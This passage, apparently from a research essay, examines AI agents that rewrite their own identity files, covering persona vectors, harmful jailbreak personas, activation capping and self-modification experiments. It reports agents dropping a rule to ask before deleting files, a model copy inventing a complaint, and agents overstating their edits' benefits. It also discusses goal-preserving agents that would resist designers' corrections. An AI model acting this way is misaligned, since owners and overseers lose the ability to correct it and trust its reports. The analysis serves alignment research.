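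These findings count against the idea that an agent's character gradually weakens with long use. They don't test Tallam's claim directly, because neither study looked at agents that rewrite their own descriptions. A writable file could turn a harmless early shift into a lasting one. If a coding agent revised its SOUL.md mid-session, it would describe its shifted manner, and the next session would start from that description.

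### Change, harm and learning

Total drift measures how much an agent has changed, not whether it has improved. An agent that became more honest would score as high as one that became equally less honest, because the weights $\alpha_\ell$ reflect only the importance of each layer. Some drift does seem to be for the better. In one of Ng and colleagues' studies, agents with ruthless personas added a net total of two rules protecting others in each of two runs and none in a third. Only eight of the study's 75 agent histories included any revision, so the result is weak evidence of how common such changes are, but it does show that editing a persona need not make it worse.

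Tallam accepts that agents should adapt and objects only to changes that nobody authorized. But it can be unclear whether a change was authorized. An owner who gives an agent a SOUL.md with the line "This file is yours to evolve" has approved of change in general, much as employers who hire people accept that their manner at work will develop in ways that no contract lists. General permission seems enough for a change in Sam's sense of humor, but a poor basis for a change in when Sam deletes files, since the employer would reasonably expect to be asked about that.

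Some of the drift is also learning. M-CARE counts Hazel_OC's third-week edit, about being genuinely helpful, as a real improvement even though a viral post prompted it. Hazel_OC declined to restore the original text, saying this would make it "less interesting and less effective". That may be true, but Hazel_OC is judging the edits by the same audience reaction that produced them.

An overseer therefore has to tell good changes from bad ones, and may not be able to do so from the latest output alone. Sam might write "I act quickly" after a considered request from its user or after one impatient remark. Chakraborty, Srivastava and Nandu formalize this problem in *Selective Rigidity*. They want agents to resist pressure to abandon their identity while still accepting corrections compatible with it, and they prove that any filter that uses only the agent's current behavior can score at most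 about a quarter on their measure of doing both. This supports Tallam's advice to track the whole course of an agent's changes, as much for useful learning as for safety.

Finally, feedback may reduce the bias. The toy model assumes that $e$ stays the same however far the description moves, but a Sam that keeps getting quicker will eventually delete something the user needs, and the user will complain. Suppose the bias shrinks by $k$ for every unit the description moves away from $m$. The description then settles at a distance of $e/(1-w+k)$ from $m$. With $k$ at 0.1 and $w$ at 0.9, the shift falls from 1.0 to 0.5, and even when $w$ is 1, so that the file alone determines the result, the description now stops at 1.0.

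This works only if the agent learns the consequences of a change. Sam has stopped asking questions, so it will learn of a mistake only after making it, and only if the user notices. Hazel_OC may never get a correction, because readers who enjoy a cute tone have no reason to complain that the agent now puts less emphasis on accuracy.

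## The view that existing values hold the agent in place

Feedback from users and readers may come too late to stop drift, or may never come. But an agent already has a character and some values when it considers an edit, and these might limit drift without outside help.

Two separate arguments support this view. According to the *anchor argument*, editing a file doesn't change the character trained into a model's weights, so the model that reads and revises the file keeps pulling it back toward that character. According to the *goal-preservation argument*, an agent that judges a proposed change by its present values will reject changes to those values. Evidence for one argument doesn't support the other, because the anchor argument could hold for a system with no goals, and the goal-preservation argument could hold for an agent whose values all came from a file, as long as the agent could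 work out what an edit would do.

### How researchers find a model's default character

As a model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, its *activations*. To find a trait there, researchers prompt the model to show the trait, prompt it again to avoid the trait, and average the activations over each set of replies. The difference between the two averages is a *persona vector*:

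$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{with trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without trait}}$$

According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a plain-language description of the trait is enough to produce such a vector automatically. Adding a multiple of the vector to the model's activations while it writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting a multiple weakens it. Marks and colleagues report that training data, system prompts and examples in a conversation can all move a model along the same vectors. A line in SOUL.md may therefore act on the same internal quantity that training has set, and the anchor argument depends on whether the line or the training has more influence.

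Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the default character as a whole in three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They prompted each model to play 275 roles and collected 1,200 replies per role to questions such as how it views people who take credit for others' work. They searched the models' activations for the directions along which the roles differed most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to professional roles such as consultant and evaluator. On a scale from 0 to 1, with the most extreme roles at either end, the default assistant was 0.03 from the professional end.

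The *Assistant Axis* is the difference between a model's average activations as the default assistant and its average activations across all the roles it plays. The axis seems to exist partly before a model is trained to be an assistant. When Lu and colleagues steered two models that had only been pre-trained along it, the models more often completed "My job is to" with a helpful profession such as therapist or consultant.

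### How firmly the default holds

Lu and colleagues next had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each of four topics. The tested models stayed near their default while helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. A model's position depended mostly on the user's latest message. The meaning of that message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply.

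A conversation can move a model back toward its default persona as well as away from it. In one conversation, a prompt told Qwen to play a broker of insider information, and it complied with several unethical requests. A series of ordinary how-to questions then returned its activations to the default range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns. Ordinary tasks may have the same effect on an agent that mostly does such work. But the broker prompt was a single message at the start of the conversation, whereas an agent's software gives the model its self-description on every turn.

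The models also moved furthest when users pressed them to reflect on their own workings, which is close to what an agent does when it revises its SOUL.md. A scheduled file review puts less pressure on a model than a user who insists that it stop hedging, but if the effect carries over, the anchor would be weakest while the agent is editing. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports that without a human partner, a model's character converges on whatever training reinforced most, which is a reason to expect the anchor to hold when the agent works alone. Nobody has yet measured an agent's position on the axis while it edits its own description.

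Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to its default persona. Models gave harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time when given prompts that attackers had written to impose a harmful persona, and 0.5% to 4.5% of the time when asked the same kinds of question without those prompts. Few self-edits would be as extreme as those prompts, but the result rules out a strong version of this view, that text cannot override training.

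Developers can tighten the tether. Lu and colleagues did so with *activation capping*, which changes the activations $h$ at selected layers as follows:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here $v$ is the Assistant Axis, $\langle h, v\rangle$ measures the model's position along it, and $\tau$ is a minimum. The formula adds back the shortfall only if the model is below the minimum. This cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. None of the three models was a frontier model or used step-by-step reasoning in the experiments, so the figures may not carry over to the models that run most agents today.

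The best evidence that existing values hold an agent in place comes from longer conversations. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the personas of eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, and tested them at ten points in dialogues of more than 100 rounds. The personas faded over time. The models' scores on a personality questionnaire moved toward those of the same models with no persona, and their refusals of harmful requests rose toward the normal level. The personas faded more when users asked for practical help, such as recipes and travel plans, than when they interviewed the character about itself. Every dialogue fit in the context window, so the models still had the persona text, but it influenced them less.

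An office assistant persona differs much less from the model's default character than a vampire persona does, so it may fade less. An agent also starts each session with a short conversation and a freshly loaded persona file, so the persona would presumably regain its influence each time.

### A pull away from what the owner wrote

An agent's existing values keep it close to the character its developer trained, which may differ from the one its owner described. If Sam's model is hasty by default, its training works against the sentence "I am careful and ask before acting" from the first day. The owner would see this as drift, although the model had only returned to its trained behavior.

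Paul, the agent that Fraile Navarro studied, went back to being Claude in this way when the software stopped supplying its persona. The change could be hard to see. In one variation, the user's greeting didn't mention Paul by name, and none of the ten agents without the persona text disowned Paul in their replies. When asked directly who they were, all ten said they were Claude. With the persona text in place, there were no failures in 46 trials of the original incident, including an exact replay. The agent took its identity from the file as long as the model could read it, and otherwise fell back on the identity it had from training. The sessions were far shorter than those in the study by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, which may be why the persona didn't fade.

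### Differences between models and traits

The pull is much stronger in some models than in others. In *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) told five models to answer school mathematics problems first as a strong student and then as a weak one. A model that followed its description closely would do much worse as the weak student.

| Model | Correct as strong student | Correct as weak student |
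|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 91.0% | 88.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 92.5% | 91.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 95.0% | 94.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 43.0% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 89.0% | 19.0% |

The Qwen models barely played the role, while Olmo played it convincingly. The toy model's weight on the file would therefore have to vary by language model, and an owner who switched language models could change that weight without editing the file.

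Dong and colleagues also found a way to increase it. They compared the model's scores for each possible next word under the persona prompt, $z_{\text{persona}}$, with its scores under a default prompt, $z_{\text{default}}$, and exaggerated the difference:

$$z = z_{\text{persona}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{persona}} - z_{\text{default}})$$

With $\alpha$ at 2, Qwen-2.5-14B's score as a weak student fell from 91% to 11%. The prompt had been pushing the model in the right direction, but too weakly to change its answers.

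Post-training can make a model's preferences easier to shift with a persona prompt. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, tested seven small open models before and after post-training. They changed one attribute in a persona prompt at a time, such as risk tolerance, and measured how much the model's preference between two answers shifted. After training, the average shift was between 0.76 and 4.96 times its earlier size. In OLMo-3, the first stage of post-training increased the persona's effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, though the effect of gender shrank. One likely reason is that post-training teaches models to follow prompts. It can therefore give a model a firm default character and also make it easier to prompt into a different one.

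The pull may also vary by trait. Zeng, Emami and Choi (*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, 2026) built persona vectors for 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, and had a model score the strength of each trait from 0 to 100 as they added more of its vector. All nine traits related to work as an agent, including being autonomous, curious and ethical, were already strong before any vector was added. Adding the vectors raised their scores by an average of only 3.8 points in Qwen and 2.4 in gpt-oss, compared with 21.4 and 11.3 for general traits such as sarcasm.

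This apparent anchoring may reflect the limits of the scale, since a trait that starts near the top has little room to rise. Zeng and colleagues only pushed traits upward, so their result doesn't show that an agent's ethical conduct would survive a push downward. Their test of trait pairs is more informative. When they steered Qwen with two general traits at once, the traits sometimes cancelled each other out, but this never happened when one of them was a default trait.

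Safety instructions may change a model's internal computation less than style instructions do. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) scores how deeply different system prompts alter the computation of 14 models. "Shakespearean actor" scored 0.61 and "kindergarten teacher" 0.36, while all four safety prompts scored near the bottom. If self-descriptions work the same way, rewriting Sam's tone would change more inside the model than deleting its rule about asking. That would be reassuring if the model is careful by default, but worrying if only the rule makes it so.

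A short edit could also have wider effects than its wording suggests. Marks and colleagues discuss models that, after training on insecure code, expressed a wish to harm people. They attribute this to the model inferring what sort of character would write such code and becoming more like that character overall. If a model draws similar inferences from its identity file, the line "I act quickly because my user dislikes questions" might affect more of Sam's behavior than just speed.

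### Why an agent might protect its goals

The goal-preservation argument does not depend on the weights holding the agent in place. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that almost any sufficiently advanced AI would try to protect its *utility function*, the rule that scores how desirable each outcome is. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the published version of a 2008 talk, gives the example of an agent that loves books. If a malicious arsonist persuaded it to adopt the goal of burning books, it would act against its original goal from then on. The agent has a reason to refuse because that future is terrible by its present standards. Omohundro also expected such a system to study itself closely and deliberate before making any change.

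Omohundro allowed three exceptions, in which an agent might change its utility function: if the function was about its own stored contents, if storing it took up valuable space, or if a visible new commitment to retaliate would deter an enemy. He thought the first two unlikely in practice, but both have rough counterparts in agents with writable self-descriptions. For the first, OpenClaw's template describes the agent's file as "yours to evolve", and an agent that accepted this would have present values that favor changing itself. For the second, Sam deleted the reason for its quickness because its persona block was nearly full.

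### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) gives an early formal version of the argument, proving that an agent will keep its utility function if it changes itself only when it expects a strict improvement. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues drop this requirement and show that whether the agent keeps its utility function depends on how it evaluates its future.

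In their model, an agent chooses two things at each step: an ordinary action and the utility function it will have next. It values its options by adding up the utility of everything it expects to follow:

$$\text{value} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, u(\text{history up to } k)\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over possible outcomes, $u$ gives a score from 0 to 1, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later scores count for less. Agents can differ in which $u$ they use and in how they predict their own later actions.

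- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have by then. Everitt and colleagues prove that its best plan is to adopt a function that gives every history a score of 1, because no plan can do better.
- An *ignorant* agent uses its present function but predicts that it will go on acting as it does now, whatever it changes. They prove that two plans have the same value if they differ only in a self-modification, so the agent may make a disastrous change as readily as none.
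- A *realistic* agent uses its present function and predicts the actions of the agent it would become. They prove that if it starts with the best policy, every later version of it will act as well as the original would have, by the original function's standards.

A realistic agent may still rewrite itself, for example to compute faster, as long as its conduct stays equally good. The guarantee covers only the situations the agent reaches, so a later version might act badly in others.

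Suppose an idealized Sam has a utility function that gives a day's work 0.9 if Sam checks before deleting files and 0.4 if it doesn't. It can keep this function or switch to one that gives every day a 1. After a switch, Sam would have no reason to check, and we can assume it would stop. For one day's work, the three kinds of agent would reason as follows:

| Kind of agent | Value of keeping | Value of switching | Choice |
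|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.9 | 1.0, because the new function scores any day as perfect | Switch |
| Ignorant | 0.9 | 0.9, because it expects to go on checking | Either |
| Realistic | 0.9 | 0.4, because it expects to stop checking and judges that by the old function | Keep |

If the same days repeat forever and $\gamma$ is 0.9, every value is ten times as large and the choices stay the same.

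### Whether real agents are realistic agents

The theorems apply to language-model agents only by analogy. The real Sam has no utility function and doesn't add up expected scores when it edits its persona. The effect of a sentence like "I am careful" depends on the model that reads it. The analogy is still useful for asking what an agent would need in order to protect its values.

The agent would need to foresee what an edit does. Everitt and colleagues assume that it can, and leave agents that have to learn this for later work. When Sam wrote that it acts quickly, it was drawing a conclusion about its user, and nothing suggests that it predicted the four cancelled subscriptions, so in this respect it resembles the ignorant agent. Agents can do better if they try out an edit first, as the models did in the 54 self-modification runs in *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026). But a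 trial conversation is better at revealing a change of tone than a habit that causes trouble three months later.

The agent would also need to consider the whole series of edits, because a realistic agent's sum covers its entire future, including every later change to itself. The proof proceeds step by step, showing that if the present version acts optimally, the next will too. It does not allow for edits that are merely good enough, the kind Tallam expects to add up to drift. Goal preservation therefore rules out drift only for an agent that reasons far more exactly than Sam does.

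Finally, the agent would have to judge edits by values that earlier edits have not already changed. A realistic agent protects the values it has now, including any that a bad edit has introduced. On Tuesday, a Sam that describes itself as quick might reject a proposal to restore the old sentence, calling it a waste of the user's time. Hazel_OC did something similar when it called its original instruction "less interesting", because "Be helpful and accurate" did not mention being interesting.

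The goal-preservation argument could still hold if Sam's carefulness comes partly from its weights. Editing the file would then change only part of what Sam uses to judge the edit, so Sam could still object. Marks and colleagues make a similar prediction about trained values. They predict that a Claude that prefers not to answer harmful requests would also prefer not to be retrained to answer them. But their prediction is about retraining, and it concerns a value that developers work hard to instill. Sam's habit of asking about invoices may have no such training behind it.

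### When the values worth changing are the ones that stay

Everitt and colleagues concede that keeping an agent's goals intact hardly helps if those goals were bad from the start. If the designers made a mistake, a realistic agent would resist their attempts to fix it. It might even modify itself to stop learning if learning would change its goals. A strong pull toward the trained character has the same drawback. Park and colleagues suspected that training had made Smallville's agents too agreeable, and such a pull would preserve that fault however often an agent resolved to say no.

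One reply is that a fixed fault is easier to deal with than a changing one. If an agent is stable, the results of testing it before release stay accurate, and its developer can correct a fault in every copy at once. This argument is strongest for the anchor, because a pull in the weights doesn't by itself give the agent a motive to interfere with retraining. It is weaker for goal preservation, because an agent that refuses to make bad edits to itself in order to protect its goals will also refuse good edits from its designers for the same reason.

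A better reply is that an agent can resist its own impulses to change and still accept correction from the right people. Marks and colleagues suggest giving models examples of AI characters that are comfortable with being modified or turned off, which they think are rare in fiction. If an agent's values included that comfort, protecting them would also protect its willingness to be corrected. Void's persona block contains a similar rule in plain text, that Void should refuse changes from everybody except Pfiffer. Pfiffer had made the block read-only, but an agent that could edit such a rule might also change the name in it.

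## What agents write when they are free to edit

Pfiffer's read-only flag keeps Void from changing the name in that rule, so nobody knows what Void would write without the flag. In three experiments from 2026, researchers let models edit their own self-descriptions freely. One set of models started with an empty prompt, another with characters the researchers had invented, and a third with a statement of values for a programming job.

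The three views of self-editing predict different results. If training keeps an agent's character stable, an agent that starts with an empty prompt should describe the character it already has, and one given a description of a different character should edit it toward its own. If agents grow, later versions of the text should work better than earlier ones. If they drift, the text should keep changing in some direction without working better.

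### Starting from an empty prompt

Stroganov had six models write their own system prompts from nothing. In each round, the model reads its current prompt and writes a new draft. It then tests the draft in conversations where it plays the user and a copy of itself replies, using the draft as its system prompt. After writing up what it found, it either commits the draft as its current prompt or discards it and tries another. With each commit, it leaves a note for the next round. It can end the run by declaring *convergence*, meaning that it sees no benefit in further changes. Otherwise, the run normally ends after 20 rounds.

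The models worked under three sets of instructions. In *freedom* mode they had no goal and could use the tools however they liked. In *happiness* mode they had to make themselves happier, rather than the user. In *improvement* mode they had to create a better version of themselves and decide what "better" meant. Stroganov told the models in every mode that they were free to stop. He ran each combination of model and mode three times, for a total of 54 runs and 3,727 test conversations.

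| Model | Freedom | Happiness | Improvement | Share of runs that stopped | Drafts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 100% | 71.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 100% | 68.2% |
| Grok-4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 67% | 18.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 44% | 15.8% |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 22% | 43.8% |
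| GPT-4o | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 11% | 3.6% |

Stroganov concludes that stopping depends mainly on the model and much less on the instructions. That is true of the two Claude models, which always stopped, but instructions made a large difference for the other four. Those four stopped in 9 of 12 runs with no goal, 3 of 12 when pursuing happiness, and 1 of 12 when trying to improve. (Grok's three improvement runs hit a technical limit after 18 or 19 rounds, so they might have stopped later.) For these models, a template with an instruction to keep improving could lead to many more edits than a template without one.

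Claude Opus usually stopped editing within three rounds. In one run it wrote that it had tried 19 scenarios and found no clear failures, so it had no grounds for another change. An agent protecting its values would also stop, but Claude's stated reason was a lack of evidence that an edit would help.

The models also tested their drafts differently. GPT-4o asked its copy friendly, unrelated questions, such as how its day was going and what brought it joy, and rarely followed up on the answers. Claude Opus pressed its copy on what it had just said. In one exchange, the copy complained that its prompt mentioned "sycophancy" several times. Claude replied that the word didn't appear there, and the copy admitted that it had made the complaint up. A model can misreport its self-description even with the text in front of it, which is a reason to check the file instead of asking the agent.

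### The same values in changing words

Stroganov let one improvement run continue past the usual limit to see whether GPT-4o would ever stop revising its prompt. It still hadn't stopped after 101 rounds. The prompt stayed between about 200 and 300 words for most of the run, but in a typical round of GPT-4o's improvement runs, roughly 30% of the distinct words were new. In the fiftieth version, which it called a "remarkable evolution", GPT-4o kept all eight sections of the previous prompt and changed "Enhanced" to "Unbounded" and "Adaptive" to "Dynamic".

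Stroganov measured this turnover with *Jaccard similarity*. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of distinct words in two prompts, it is the number of words they share divided by the number of words that appear in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The word-overlap score is 1 if two consecutive prompts use exactly the same words and 0 if they share none. GPT-4o's consecutive prompts typically scored around 0.5, while Grok's improvement prompts soon scored above 0.9. In one round, Grok only added "health literacy" to a list and described this as "a genuine step forward".

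These scores measure vocabulary, which can change a great deal while the meaning stays the same. An edit can also reverse the meaning without changing the vocabulary. "I ask before I act", Sam's original rule, and "I act before I ask", which is close to what Sam became, contain the same four distinct words, so their similarity is 1. A reviewer who looked only at edits that changed many words would read a lot of GPT-4o's rephrasing and miss this reversal.

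Gemini replaced its whole persona almost every round. In one happiness run it became "The Weaver", who found joy in knotting threads together, and then "The Gardener", reasoning that a tapestry is dead and doesn't grow. Over 20 rounds, the Weaver appeared three times and the Gardener four. Tallam's measure of total drift compares an agent at two points in time, so it could show little change between two appearances of the Weaver and miss the changes in between.

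When asked to make itself happier, GPT-5.1 wrote itself permissions, such as "It is okay to plainly like how you work." It kept adding more and never judged the list complete, so its prompts grew from around 400 words to between 900 and 2,800. In one of its happiness runs, Claude Sonnet expanded its prompt from 269 words to 371, then cut it over four rounds to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." Unlike Sam, Sonnet had plenty of room, but it cut its instructions on how to apply its values because it regarded them as overhead.

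### What the models had in common

Despite these differences, the prompts endorsed similar values. Stroganov had a Claude model break the first and last prompt of each run into separate statements and name the value behind each one. Clarity, curiosity and honesty each appeared in at least five of the nine runs of every model. Helpfulness fell short of this only for GPT-4o, where it appeared in four runs. A search of all 134 freedom-mode prompts for words about domination, deception or seizing power found none.

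It is somewhat reassuring that none of the models wrote itself a sinister character. But five runs out of nine is weak grounds for calling a value universal, and Stroganov counted GPT-4o's talk of accuracy and transparency as honesty. The shared values are also so broad that an assistant would be unlikely to reject them. Two agents could both value honesty and clarity but disagree about whether to ask before deleting a file, which is the kind of value that changed in Sam's case.

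The vocabulary of values also changed between the first prompt and the last. In 22 of the 54 runs, at least one of four groups of words (for honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty) disappeared from one version to the next. Sonnet's eight words, for instance, include none for helpfulness or uncertainty.

A more direct test of the anchor argument compares what a model writes about itself in its prompt with how it answers without one. Stroganov asked each model three neutral questions without a prompt, such as what its core values were, and collected two answers to each question. A program then checked which of 14 groups of value words appeared in those answers and in the model's final prompts. Gemini was no longer available, but the other five models' final prompts overlapped more with their own answers than with those of the other models.

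The differences were small, from 0.17 for GPT-4o down to 0.03 for Grok on a scale from 0 to 1, partly because most models mentioned nearly all 14 groups. Final prompts by the same model also overlapped more (0.59) than those by different models (0.48). We would expect this if models write their trained character into the file, and it is the best evidence so far that they do.

The experiment started with an empty prompt, though, which limits what we can conclude from it. A model with nothing in its prompt has little to draw on except its training and the experimenter's instructions, so we would expect its training to show in what it writes. Sam began with a description its owner had written, and we can't tell from the experiment whether training would lead Sam to revise that description toward the model's default or keep it as it was.

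The instructions could also override part of the default. In one run where GPT-4o was asked to make itself happier, it had removed every mention of being an AI by its tenth version, and its final prompt began, "In the boundless dance of existence, I find deep joy". In one of Grok's runs with the same instruction, it replaced its name with "Lumen" in the first version.

### Whether the edits made the answers better

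In improvement mode, the models explained why each new version was better. Stroganov checked a sample of these claims with a blind audit. For each edit, the audit took a question the model had used in its own tests and generated two new answers, one under the old prompt and one under the new. The same model, running on the old prompt, then picked the better answer without knowing which was which. It judged each pair twice, with the order of the answers reversed the second time. An answer won only if the model chose it both times; otherwise, the audit recorded no detectable difference.

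Some of the 76 comparisons pitted the first prompt a model wrote against no prompt at all. The new prompt won 9 of these 16, lost 5 and made no difference in 2. The remaining 60 compared one written version with the next:

| Model | Comparisons | Newer version better | Older version better | No detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
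| Grok-4 | 19 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 16 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 19 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| All five | 60 | 9 | 11 | 40 |

Most of the models' edits made their answers neither better nor worse, and the rest were about as likely to hurt as to help. GPT-5.1 did worst. Its improvement prompts grew from roughly 800 words to 2,400, and the judge often preferred the shorter, more focused answers from the earlier version. The Claude models stopped so early that there were only six later comparisons, too few to show whether they edit well.

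GPT-4o's verdict changed with the order of the answers in all 19 cases. The answers may have been equally good, but a judge that favored whichever answer came first would give the same result. Stroganov also tried the bare model as a second judge, but that was still GPT-4o. The audit therefore shows that GPT-4o couldn't tell its own versions apart, but a person might have been able to.

A model's replies vary between attempts even under the same prompt, so a better answer in one test conversation may be luck. Stroganov searched 631 notes in which models justified an edit or a decision to stop, and found none in which a model raised this possibility or repeated a test to check. Sam would make the same mistake if it tried out "I act quickly" in one conversation that happened to go well and concluded that the line had helped.

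With three runs per combination, one different outcome would change a model's stopping rate in that mode by 33 percentage points. The differences between Claude and GPT-4o are too large for that to matter much, but the difference between Gemini, which stopped in two of nine runs, and GPT-5.1, which stopped in four, may be due to chance. The providers may also add hidden instructions, so "empty" describes only the part of the prompt that Stroganov controlled.

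### Editing a character that somebody else wrote

Ng and colleagues wrote 25 starting characters for the agents in MicroVerse, ranging from deeply helpful to ruthless, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 play all of them. Many of these characters could hardly have come from the model's training. Kael, a water engineer, wants the water to flow for everyone, while Skarn, a raider, believes that "the strong eat". Each profile includes a list of *moral boundaries*, things the character will not do. Kael won't poison a well, and even Skarn won't torture anyone.

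In the main study, Ng and colleagues ran the world nine times for up to 300 turns, with three random seeds at each of three levels of water use. Unlike Void, the agents saw their original profile next to the current one on every turn.

Across the nine runs, the agents added 111 moral boundaries. The largest group, 27 (24%), concerned self-deception. Sela, a teacher searching the desert for lost students, added, "I will not lie to myself about why I am afraid". Seraveth, an exiled negotiator, wrote, "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." Drusa, a cult leader, promised not to use spiritual language "to mask the will to power".

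Boundaries of this kind concern how an agent interprets its own conduct. Sam got this wrong when it took "just sort it out" to mean that its user disliked questions. A line such as "I will not mistake my guesses for my user's wishes" might have helped, if Sam had acted on it.

### Ruthless characters and Hale the trader

Counting an agent's new rules can make it look much kinder than the content of those rules would. In one run at the lowest level of water use, the seven ruthless characters together had a net gain of nine boundaries. When Ng and colleagues merged close paraphrases and counted only rules that protect other people, the gain fell to one. Mire, a drifter who started with no boundaries, had added five, but four were about Mire itself or had no moral content.

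Hale, a water trader, left the longest record of self-editing. Its original values included "Scarcity is opportunity", and its profile described it as "constitutionally allergic to charity". Hale died of thirst or violence before reflecting in six of the nine runs, but in another it revised its profile five times. It added a commitment to admit when it broke its boundaries, and wrote that it had broken them "through *reorganization*, not through clear choice". It coined "search-theater" for looking busy without searching effectively. By the end, its description of its personality included "capable of self-deception".

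Hale never completed a trade in that run, though its edits read like growing self-knowledge and might count as a success to a builder who hopes agents will develop a character of their own. Its account of its failings became more elaborate, but the profile alone can't show whether its searching improved. The other Hales began with the same profile, and six of them never got the chance to write anything, so the one detailed record comes from a Hale that lasted unusually long.

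How often agents edit also depends on when the software lets them. In a separate 40-turn test, Ng and colleagues varied the total importance of new memories that an agent needed before it could reflect. Five of the 25 agents revised their profile at a threshold of 40, two at 80, and one at 150. The first revision also came later as the threshold rose, at an average of turn 18.6, then 27, then 35.

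Arithmetic explains most of this. An agent can save one memory per turn. If it rated every memory 3, which the instructions describe as minor but worth keeping, it would reach 40 points after 14 turns and 80 after 27, but would have only 120 when the test ended. A designer who sets such a threshold is deciding how often the character can change, perhaps without realizing it.

### Why MicroVerse doesn't reveal a cause

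Ng and colleagues decline to say why these agents wrote about self-deception. Harsh conditions could have pushed the agents to reconsider who they were. Training might have taught Haiku to talk about honesty and self-awareness no matter which character it plays. Or the instructions might have prompted this kind of writing.

The instructions place two versions of the agent side by side and ask whether experience has changed it. This makes the gap between who the agent claims to be and who it has become an obvious subject, even though the instructions never use the phrase "self-deception". The instructions are also inconsistent about change. The reflection prompt says that most reflections change nothing, which may explain why revisions were rare in the 40-turn test, while the system prompt ends by telling the agent to "become whoever you become".

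To separate these explanations, Ng and colleagues would need agents without an assigned character, a world with plenty of water, and a reflection prompt that hides the original profile. They plan to test all three but have not done so yet. Even in the easiest of the three conditions they have run, every agent read in its instructions that there was less water than people needed. The supply was nominally sufficient, since the central well produced about 37 units of water per turn and the 25 agents together used at least 25.

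The count of 27 is also provisional. Ng and colleagues noticed the theme after reading the boundaries, and no independent raters have checked their grouping. The 111 boundaries came from 25 characters who met and talked in a shared world, so the characters could have influenced one another's ideas.

If the anchor argument is right, ruthless characters should become kinder more often than helpful ones become cruel. Ng and colleagues set out to test this prediction, and the few relevant edits in the 40-turn test matched it. The ruthless characters gained some rules protecting others, while the deeply helpful ones neither gained nor lost any. With so few edits, though, the result could easily have been different.

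### Values that a coding agent works by

A programming task provides an independent measure of whether the agent is doing well, which the other two experiments lacked. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) had Claude Opus 5 improve a program over 15 sessions of up to half an hour each. Every session started from the last saved version of the code, and the agent remembered only what it had saved from earlier sessions. At the start it read an instruction file with a statement of values about 135 words long.

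The statements came from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, which opposes *openness to change* to *conservation* and *self-enhancement* to *self-transcendence*. Under the openness statement, the agent should prefer bold transformations and regard "good enough" as failure. Under the conservation statement, it should prefer the smallest, best-tested step, and "a solved problem is done". For comparison, some agents read only that they had no inherent values, and others read a placebo about birdsong and afternoon light.

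Liang and colleagues first kept the statements fixed. They ran each version ten times on six tasks and scored the finished programs on data the agents had never seen. To compare two groups of runs they used *Cliff's delta*:

$$\delta = P(\text{run with values scores higher}) - P(\text{run without values scores higher})$$

Two groups of ten runs make 100 pairs, so a delta of 0.60 means that, with no ties, the runs with values won 80 pairs and lost 20. Over all six tasks, openness had a delta of +0.38 against no values, and conservation had a delta of −0.27. Self-transcendence did slightly worse than no values, and neither self-enhancement nor the placebo made a clear difference.

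The contrast was sharpest in a programming-contest problem about fishing, in which the program draws a shape to enclose many mackerel and few sardines. All ten openness runs beat all ten conservation runs. Every conservation agent kept a method that searches column by column, while every openness agent adopted a more flexible one. On all six tasks, openness agents wrote longer and more complex programs on average than agents with no values.

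A short text in the instruction file can in principle influence months of decisions, because each session builds on the code from the last. But these statements are closer to rules for the job than to a description of character. The file also includes an instruction to choose whichever change "most advances your values", which most identity files lack. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance, because Liang and colleagues made dozens of comparisons without correcting for their number. For example, the text about birdsong significantly lowered the score in the tile game 2048.

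### What happened when the values became editable

Liang and colleagues then repeated the fishing task with agents that could revise their values in every session. The safety rules stayed fixed, so an agent could rewrite its preference for bold changes but not the rule against weakening its own tests.

| Starting values | Mean score, fixed | Mean score, editable | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 571,927 | 557,242 | −14,685 |
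| Self-transcendence | 559,474 | 548,128 | −11,346 |
| None | 550,220 | 552,375 | +2,155 |
| Placebo | 549,616 | 542,313 | −7,303 |
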